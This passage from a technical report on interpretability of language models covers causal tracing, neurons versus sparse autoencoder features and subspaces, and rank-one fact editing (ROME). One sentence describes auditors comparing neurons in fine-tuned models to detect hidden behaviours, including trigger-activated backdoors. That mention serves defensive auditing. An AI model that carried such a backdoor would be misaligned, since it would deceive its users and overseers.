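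The order of the words also limits what the model can recall at the subject. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its state at "Needle" does not depend on the later words "is in downtown". That state is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the height or the architect. At most, the middle layers can retrieve a collection of properties there, and a later step has to select the right one. The late attention layers are a natural candidate for that step. Recalling the city would then take at least two steps in different places, even if the first happened entirely in the middle MLP layers.

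This may also explain a disagreement about layers. Niu and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues placed facts in the top layers while Meng and colleagues placed them in the middle. But Dai and colleagues looked only at the answer's position, and Meng and colleagues also found that late layers matter there. The models differ too, since BERT can read the whole question before it processes the subject.

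Causal tracing is also too coarse to identify neurons. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, or 64,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 8.7-point effect comes from restoring a single vector, but that vector includes everything the attention and MLP layers up to layer 15 have added at that position.

Averages also hide differences between facts. When the researchers picked the best ten MLP layers separately for each prompt, at any position, the average probability rose to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. Choosing the best of many results exaggerates the effect somewhat, but the important location does vary. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". For Madame de Montesson, the model's prediction of where she died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame", so the model may have relied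 on her title without having stored anything about her in particular.

The broad pattern was similar in models with 334 million to 20 billion weights, although attention in the first few layers played a larger role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Niu and colleagues found this pattern less stable. They could not distinguish an early MLP stage from a late attention stage in their traces for grammar or for many individual facts.

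### Noise or another landmark

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of random noise and got similar results as long as the noise was strong enough. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome", and the researchers measure how far restoring a state moves the model back towards "Paris".

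They tested 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. Restoring several layers together also made the effect look more concentrated than summing the individual layers' effects did.

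Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it would never reach on real text. They found some evidence for this in a task where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One part of the first attention layer normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. With noise, it largely stopped detecting the repetition, and tracing made it look harmful.

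But the two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can hide the fact that the subject is a landmark, while "The Colosseum" still indicates a famous building in a European capital. Restoring a state after noise can therefore help by recovering general information, such as the need to name a city. After a replacement, only information that distinguishes the two buildings can help. If this explains the difference between the peaks, part of the original peak reflects what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is, and the smaller peak is a better measure of where the model recalls the tower's city.

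Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results from noise, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement produced the sharper peak. They generally recommend replacement, along with measuring the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Measuring probability alone can miss a component that lowers the right answer's score, because a probability already close to zero can hardly fall further.

### Reading a neuron's contribution with the J-lens

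Geva and colleagues compared neurons' output vectors directly with token vectors, which ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output. To study what neurons add to the residual stream, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

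Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the calculation. One makes a small change to the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and measures how the final layer's vector changes. Averaging this response over many positions and prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$. If $U$ is the matrix of stored token vectors, the scores for a neuron with output vector $v_i$ are

$$U J_\ell\, v_i$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and "Paris" has the token vector (0, 1). A neuron's output vector is (1, 0), so a direct comparison gives a score of zero. But suppose that for every unit of the first number, later layers add two units to the second on average. Then

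$$J_\ell\, v_i = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the score for "Paris" is 2. The neuron promotes "Paris" through later layers, even though its own output vector has nothing in common with the token.

The average can also mislead, because a neuron's output may affect later layers differently in different contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add noise that corrupts the average. Their version, which mostly discards these positions, more reliably recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), each pattern the lens finds corresponds to a particular word, which the model need not go on to produce. A contribution that no single word describes would therefore be harder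 to recognise.

*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to such tools, describes a lens's output as only "maybe causally relevant". Shone and Dunlap therefore also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers to see what happened.

The sign of the activation matters for these readings. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking program and the Gospel author has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector. Someone who read the output vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

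Neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts at once, and this one adds only "John", which makes it easy to interpret. But it also fits the objection from Niu and colleagues. The two facts share the word "John", and the neuron's output doesn't indicate which John is meant. The neuron stores a word that many facts can use, but it doesn't store either fact.

### One fact, many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 20. If the meaning stays the same, neurons in different layers can add to the same concept. That would allow the redundancy seen in the six neurons for "an", and it is consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact. Knowing the layer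 would then be less useful for locating a fact. But moving an output vector tests only half of the conjecture, because a neuron in another layer would also need an input that makes it fire at the right times.

Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several paths to the answer. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' finding that switching off about four neurons in BERT lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. A few neurons can contribute a lot to the correct answer while the others keep it the model's top choice.

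The related concepts are weaker evidence if many other neurons would also seem related to the fact. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, many active neurons will relate to France, buildings or travel, whether or not they affect the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Here, that means checking whether equally active neurons with no effect on the answer seem just as related to the fact.

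If the finding holds up, no neuron is dedicated to the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model might produce "Paris" with neurons for France, capital cities and famous monuments, all of which it also uses for other facts. Only the combination of neurons that the tower's name activates would be specific to the tower. That combination depends on the neurons' input vectors and on the layers before them, so it could not be identified from output vectors alone.

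## Neurons, learned features and subspaces on the same tests

If only a combination of neurons is specific to the Eiffel Tower, the combination may be a better unit than a single neuron. Researchers have two common ways of finding such combinations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace for one concept chosen in advance. Several studies have scored SAE directions, DAS subspaces and single neurons on the same tests, but their results differ on which is best.

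### How SAEs and DAS find their units

An SAE is a small second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activation vector $x$ from a few active parts:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, either with a penalty or by setting all but the $k$ largest to zero. The SAE is trained without concept labels, so researchers work out what the features mean afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

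In the two-neuron layer described earlier, an SAE with two features would ideally find the direction (1, 0) for "French" and (1, 1) for "legal". It would then need both features to rebuild a French contract, (2, 1). An SAE with a third feature could give French contracts the direction (2, 1) and rebuild them from that feature alone. SAE training favours this solution because it uses fewer active features, even though "French contract" is not a separate concept in the layer.

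Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) described DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It requires pairs of prompts, along with the answer that the model should give if the concept took its value from the other prompt:

1. The model reads a base prompt and a source prompt, which produce the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. DAS replaces the part of $h_b$ that lies in some subspace with the same part of $h_s$.
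3. The later layers continue from the new vector, and gradient descent adjusts the subspace until the model gives the desired answer.

If the rows of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new vector is

$$h = h_b + R^{T}R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

Suppose we want to give an English contract, (1, 1), the language of a French poem, (1, 0). Swapping along the direction (1, −1) produces (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second number from the first, as before, shows that the text is now French to degree 1, but it is legal only to degree 0.5, down from 1. A test that measured only the language would miss this loss and give the subspace a perfect score.

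### Two hundred neurons for a rule of grammar

Arora and colleagues measured how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. Their benchmark, from Marks and colleagues (2025), pairs unfinished sentences that need different verb forms, such as "The parents" ("are") and "The parent" ("is"). Harder sentences put a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each of the four sentence types has 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

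For each kind of unit, the researchers ranked the units by an attribution score, kept the top ones as the circuit and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured $m$, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. Writing $M$ for the intact model, $C$ for the circuit, $\bar{C}$ for everything outside it and $\varnothing$ for the model with all units of that kind ablated, they calculated

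$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Despite its name, completeness should be low, because ablating the circuit should remove the behaviour. If $m$ is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

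Circuits made from neurons (the activations inside the MLP layers) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute this difference to the privileged basis inside the layer. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates to represent the model's own units, which made learned features look much better by contrast.

Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. The researchers then switched to RelP, which calculates gradients while holding constant the attention weights, the factor that rescales each layer's input, and the fraction of its input that the Swish function lets through. RelP also halves the gradient wherever two numbers are multiplied. If a gated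 neuron multiplies 2 by 3, multiplying each factor by its ordinary gradient credits each with the full product, 6. Halving the gradients credits each factor with 3, so the credits add up to the product.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with SAE features. RelP only chose the neurons, and the final test ran on the unmodified model. Some of the apparent advantage of learned features had therefore come from the way researchers searched for important neurons. RelP also needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions, and neurons also did well when the method used only the original sentences, without their singular or plural counterparts.

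Two hundred is about 0.04% of the model's 459,000 neurons. It is also far below the numbers per token that inneratom-ai found, but that test set the other neurons to zero and required the model to preserve its predictions across ordinary text. Here the circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, and the other neurons are held at their average values, which may supply much of what the sentences have in common. The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so it may include fewer than 200 different neurons.

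The comparison with SAEs was uneven in two ways. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP layers' outputs, while the neurons came from inside the layers, so the two kinds of unit described different vectors. The researchers also let an SAE circuit include the SAE's error, the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct. This helps the SAE because the error counts as one unit but can contain any number of concepts.

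The neurons' connections are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. That averages 100 outgoing connections per neuron, far too many to follow by hand.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Grammar is a favourable case for single units, since a language model uses it constantly. Arora and colleagues also studied a question that takes two steps of factual recall, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had traced such questions in another model with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that are trained to reproduce what MLP layers compute. They found features for "Texas" between those for "Dallas" and "Austin", so the model seemed to identify the state first and then its capital.

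For the same question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked out 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them by hand into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
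| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "State" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

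These interventions are better evidence than the labels. Neither "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Dallas, and the researchers would probably not have put a neuron for words ending in "un" in a group called "Say Austin" if they had not been looking for such a group. The other 234 neurons are also unexplained, although their scores show that they matter. But the steering results would be hard to explain if the groups were arbitrary.

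One neuron in layer 23 has a description concerning the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on a set of 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron helps determine which of these two related answers the model gives, and it does so for many states. It does not store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, so the result does not conflict with the finding that changing a fact usually takes many neurons.

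### Swapping one attribute at a time

Both of these experiments chose units by their effect on the answer. *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether a method can separate several attributes of the same thing. For example, researchers might take the unit that supposedly represents the country in a model's activations for Paris and replace its value with the one from Tokyo. The model should then say that Paris is in Japan, but still say that it is in Europe. The benchmark scores both whether the intended attribute changes and whether the others stay the same, so it would penalise the swap above that made a contract French but less legal.

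In Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of DAS that was also trained to leave other attributes unchanged. SAE features scored lower. Huang and colleagues concluded that researchers have to look beyond single neurons for concepts spread across an activation vector.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL in a broader set of tests, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark). One part tests how well methods locate the variables in a calculation, such as the carried 1 in a sum. DAS again did best, and SAE features did no better than "neurons". Another part tests methods for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues report that RelP performed best among attribution methods on that part.

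However, the "neurons" in the DAS comparisons were coordinates of the residual stream. Those axes are mostly arbitrary, so the results are weak evidence about neurons inside MLP layers. They are stronger evidence against SAEs, whose features are supposed to be more meaningful than arbitrary coordinates. Coordinates can do as well as SAE features partly because the method may choose a large set of them, and a large enough set can contain a concept even if no single coordinate in it means anything.

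DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark tests. Its score helps estimate how well a subspace can do, but doesn't show that someone could have found the subspace without already knowing the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a successful swap can also mislead by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using. Suppose neuron A differs by 1 between two prompts but no later layer reads it, while neuron B would affect the answer but is the same on both prompts. Swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the answer. Swapping along the direction (1, 1) turns the difference of (1, 0) into a change of (½, ½), which moves neuron B and may change the answer. A researcher could then conclude that this direction carries the concept, although the model never used it that way.

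Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) started from learned subspaces for addition and arrived at 28 neurons, 0.2% of the 14,336 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Here the subspace and the neurons describe much the same mechanism. The subspace shows what information the model is using, and the neurons are the parts of the network that handle it. The attribution score of Shilov's team recovered most of these neurons without learning a subspace, so they are less likely to be an artefact of the original search.

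### Facts, detectors and steering

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Arora and colleagues for factual knowledge. They found that SAE features influenced a model's expression of facts more strongly than neurons did and were easier to interpret. Features were also better than neurons for distinguishing between related and unrelated facts and for removing private information.

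This fits the evidence that a fact involves many neurons. A feature can combine the contributions of all of them, so removing one feature may have as much effect as removing a whole group of neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and one learned feature captures all ten contributions. If a test removes one unit at a time, the feature looks ten times as important as any of the neurons. If the test allows circuits of up to ten units, neurons and features do equally well. Both results would be correct, but neurons look like a poor unit only in the first.

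Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream, neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

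The difference between the two tasks is understandable because what counts as harmful depends partly on where people draw the line. A classifier can learn where that line is from labelled examples, but no neuron needs to follow it. Steering only requires a vector that pushes the model in the right direction, and a neuron's output vector may already do that. A neuron or feature can also detect a concept well but steer the model poorly, because being active is different from affecting the output. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two learned features for "green" and notes that two features can be active on the same prompt while only one influences the output. Ranking a feature's connections to later features modestly improved a language model's guesses about which feature would have a steering effect.

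Neurons have another practical advantage in fine-tuned models, which have received extra training on a narrower set of texts. An auditor can compare each neuron directly with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to look for hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger appears. An SAE trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one less well, and Arora and colleagues point out that using learned features to follow a model through training takes extra computation.

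### Why the rankings differ

The tests vary in so many ways at once that their rankings are hard to compare:

| Test | Where the units lie | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement (Arora and colleagues) | Neurons inside MLP layers; SAE features elsewhere | Sentence pairs, used to rank existing units | Neurons about equal to SAE features |
| Separating attributes (RAVEL) | Residual stream | DAS trains on them | DAS above SAE features |
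| Locating variables (MIB) | Residual stream | DAS trains on them | DAS best; SAE features no better than coordinates |
| Detecting harmful text (Shone and Dunlap) | Neurons inside MLP layers | Only the classifiers train on them | Trained classifiers usually better than neurons |
| Steering (Shone and Dunlap) | Neurons' output vectors | None for neurons | Neurons about equal to trained methods |

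Most of the apparent conflict between MIB and Arora and colleagues probably comes from where the units are located. If moving from an MLP layer's output to the activations inside it makes circuits 100 times smaller, we can't infer how neurons would have performed from a result about residual coordinates. But the residual stream also contains what attention layers write, so a test of neurons alone could miss a concept that a subspace would capture.

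A method that trains on labels for "country", as DAS does, should find a better unit for "country" than one that divides up the whole layer without a target concept. DAS is therefore a good choice for checking whether a model uses a known concept, but it can't help find a concept that nobody has thought of. Neurons and SAE features both provide a ready-made list of units to search, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with DAS.

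The task affects the result too. Verb agreement has two possible answers and comes up constantly, so it makes sense for a model to have neurons dedicated to it. An attribute such as a city's country has many possible values, which may be better stored as positions in a shared subspace than in a separate unit for each value. A single study that used both kinds of task to compare neurons inside the MLP layers, features trained on those same activations, and DAS subspaces would separate these explanations better than more comparisons like these.

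### What SAEs leave out

Neurons describe an MLP layer's activations exactly, while an SAE only approximates them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that researchers underestimate how much this error harms a model's predictions. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made the predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing circuits through several layers requires several SAEs, which could make the predictions worse still.

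The usual way of reporting the error can make it look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero and to 2.5 when they replace them with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then "recovers" 95% of the loss, because the loss rises by 0.5 instead of 10. But an increase of 0.5 means the probability of the right token typically falls by 39%. In reply to Bushnaq, leogao agreed that comparing with zeroed activations gives misleadingly large numbers, and proposed also judging SAEs by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to training computation is hard to do accurately, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

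The objection also applies to neurons in a weaker form. Neurons describe a layer exactly only if researchers keep all of them. Dropping the weak activations to make an explanation readable introduces reconstruction error, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 3 4B. The fair comparison is between the error of a few hundred neurons and that of a few hundred features, which is closer to what Arora and colleagues measured.

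SAE features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the SAE's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete set of basic units. When they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. But they also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many features split into more general parts, so larger SAEs were not simply more complete. A feature for Einstein contained parts related to science, Germany and fame.

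The feature for French contracts in the two-neuron layer shows how this can happen. It also shows absorption, a related problem that Arora and colleagues mention, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Once French contracts have their own feature, the "French" feature no longer needs to fire on them. Someone who read only its activations would see it fire on other French text but not on contracts, and switching it off would not affect French contracts.

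Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units by other methods or choosing an SAE size that suits the task. Choosing by task is reasonable if features are tools for a particular purpose, just as a biologist can study an animal as organs or as cells without deciding which division is the true one. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants a complete list of the concepts a model represents. Neurons avoid part of this problem because the model fixes their number and directions. But they don't settle how finely to divide concepts, since a larger network can have several specific neurons where a smaller one has a single broad neuron, as Cammarata found in image models.

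Cammarata objects more generally that researchers who work with SAEs start from a list of hypothetical features, keep improving the method for extracting them and usually ignore the original network. Even researchers who accept SAEs find them awkward to use on whole conversations. According to a 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice rather than anything relevant to safety. Anthropic's researchers have tried averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation before applying an SAE. Using neurons instead would not solve the problem of too many activations, because far more neurons than SAE features are usually active on each token.

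### Features in random networks

A feature can also be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

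In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. In a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because each token normally starts as the same vector every time it appears, even when the network's weights are random. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "Tuesday" and is very easy to describe.

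Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Features in random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. The researchers accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but average description scores often fail to reveal them.

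Other studies did find a gap in scores between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues argue that chess is a poor guide to language, where many concepts are rare and correspond to particular words.

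The result mainly weakens arguments that rely on readable descriptions, including those for neurons. For example, a neuron that fired on a single word could easily pass the test in which a judge used descriptions from Tigges and colleagues to recognise passages. Running that test on a model with random weights would show how much of the judge's accuracy depends on the model's training. The result does not undermine the evidence from ablation in the same way, because a random network cannot choose the right verb and so has no such behaviour for a circuit to preserve or remove.

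## How a rank-one edit rewrites a fact

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's activations while it was running. Fact editing changes the weights, so the model gives a different answer from then on. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds a rank-one matrix to the second weight matrix of one MLP layer. Dai and colleagues had earlier edited facts by changing the output vectors of a few selected neurons. ROME doesn't select neurons, and it usually changes the output vector of every neuron in the layer.

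### A matrix as a memory

Call the second matrix $W$. Its input is the list $k$ of the layer's neuron activations at one token, and its output $Wk$ goes into the residual stream. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described how a matrix like this can work as a memory, with $k$ as the key and $v = Wk$ as the value. If the keys are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the following matrix stores every pair without error:

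$$W = \sum_j v_j k_j^{T}$$

Multiplying it by $k_1$ gives $v_1$, because $k_1^{T}k_1 = 1$ and all the other products are zero. But a layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so it has room for only 6,400 perpendicular keys, and the activation patterns of real subjects overlap. Kohonen's solution was to accept small errors and choose the $W$ that minimises their total square, $\sum_j |v_j - Wk_j|^2$. The answer is

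$$W = \sum_j v_j \,(C^{-1}k_j)^{T}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j k_j^{T}$$

This is the same sum with $C^{-1}k_j$ in place of $k_j$. The matrix $C$ is the second moment of the keys. Its diagonal shows how strongly each neuron fires across the keys, and its other entries show which neurons fire together.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* treats each neuron as a memory cell with its own key and value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still treats each neuron's output vector as a separate feature. In the linear-memory view, a neuron is instead one coordinate of every key, and a stored key-value pair may involve all the neurons.

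In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau, Liu and colleagues used this view to edit networks that generate images. A key was the list of activations at one location in the image, and its value determined what the network drew around that location. In one example, the user copied a rider's helmet, pasted it onto a horse's head and marked the heads of a few other horses. The edited network then drew hats on horses in new images. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies the same formula to classifiers.

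### Deriving the update

Suppose we want the key $k_*$ to return a new value $v_*$. Many matrices would do this, so we choose the one that changes the outputs for the old keys as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise} \;\sum_j |\hat{W}k_j - Wk_j|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the goal this way. Bau's and Meng's teams instead minimised the distance between $\hat{W}k_j$ and the stored value $v_j$. If $W$ is already the least-squares fit to the old pairs, the two sums differ only by a constant, so they have the same solution. But training a language model doesn't fit $W$ to a list of pairs, and the 2024 version doesn't assume that it does.

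Let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the correction we want at the new key, and let $\delta$ be one row of the change $\hat{W} - W$. This row adds $\sum_j (\delta k_j)^2 = \delta C \delta^{T}$ to the total we are minimising, and $\delta k_*$ has to equal the matching entry of $r$. At the minimum, $C\delta^{T}$ must be a multiple of $k_*$, which makes $\delta$ a multiple of $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$. The same holds for every row, and only the multiple differs. The whole change is therefore one column times one row:

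$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, as required. The change has rank one because we asked for one new pair, although nothing in the problem limited its rank.

The row depends only on the new key and on $C$, which researchers can compute once and reuse for every edit. The new value affects only $\Lambda$. Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the edit because the constant cancels, so an average over a sample of keys works as well as a sum.

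The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $s(k)\,r$, where

$$s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

This share is 1 for the new key and 0 for keys whose outputs the edit doesn't change. It measures how similar $k$ is to $k_*$, and $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to common patterns of activity. If two subjects have in common only a neuron that fires on almost every token, the share will be small.

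### A worked example

In a small example, a layer has two neurons, the residual stream has two numbers, and $W$ is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The old keys are (1, 0), which occurred twice, and (0, 1), which occurred once, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. We want the key (1, 1) to return (1, 3) instead of (1, 1).

1. The correction is $r$ = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2).
2. Dividing the entries of the key by 2 and 1 gives $C^{-1}k_*$ = (0.5, 1).
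3. The dot product of (0.5, 1) with the key is 1.5.
4. Dividing the correction by 1.5 gives $\Lambda$ = (0, 1.33).

The change to the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.33 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.67 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 1) now returns (1, 3). The key (1, −0.5) still returns itself, because its correction is 0.67 − 0.5 × 1.33 = 0. But (1, 0) now returns (1, 0.67), because it gets one third of the correction, and (0, 1) returns (0, 2.33).

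These side effects are the smallest possible in total. Several other changes to the second row would also make (1, 1) return (1, 3), but they disturb the three old keys more:

| Change to the second row | Output vectors that move | Total squared change on the old keys |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Neuron 1 only | 8 |
| (0, 2) | Neuron 2 only | 4 |
| (1, 1) | Both, equally | 3 |
| (0.67, 1.33) | Both, by the formula | 2.67 |

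Here, changing both output vectors is less disruptive than changing either one alone. Of the two single-neuron edits, changing neuron 2 does less damage because neuron 2 was active on fewer of the old keys.

### What the edit does to neurons

Each column of $W$ is one neuron's output vector. The edit changes each column by adding $\Lambda$ multiplied by that neuron's entry in $C^{-1}k_*$, so all the output vectors move along the same direction, by different amounts. In the example, neuron 1's vector moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.67) and neuron 2's from (0, 1) to (0, 2.33).

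When $C$ is diagonal, a neuron's entry is its activation on the new key divided by the sum of its squared activations on the old keys. The edit changes the outgoing weights of every neuron that is active on the subject and leaves the rest unchanged. Among neurons equally active on the subject, the weights change most for those least active on the old keys.

Real neurons often fire together, so $C$ is not diagonal, and the pattern becomes less obvious. In the layer from the start of this report, French text produced the activations (1, 0) and legal text produced (1, 1). If each occurred once,

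$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an edit that changes the output for French text, the formula gives the row (1, −1), which measured "French" without "legal" in the earlier example. Neuron 2 does not fire on French text, but the edit still changes its output vector, in the opposite direction to neuron 1's. The two changes cancel on legal text, where both neurons fire.

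To change the output for legal text, the formula gives the row (0, 1). This is a single-neuron edit, the special case in which only one entry of the row is nonzero. Neuron 1 is also active on legal text, but only neuron 2's output vector changes, because neuron 2 fires on legal text and nothing else. In larger layers too, if the sample of old keys includes the subject and some neuron fires on that subject alone, the least disruptive edit changes only that neuron's output vector, however many other neurons are active. If language models had one dedicated neuron per subject, ROME would reduce to editing single neurons.

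Dai and colleagues' method also makes a rank-one change in each layer, because it adds the same vector to the output vector of every selected neuron. The change is that vector times a row with a one for each selected neuron and zeros elsewhere. The method therefore differs from ROME mainly in how it chooses the row and the vector.

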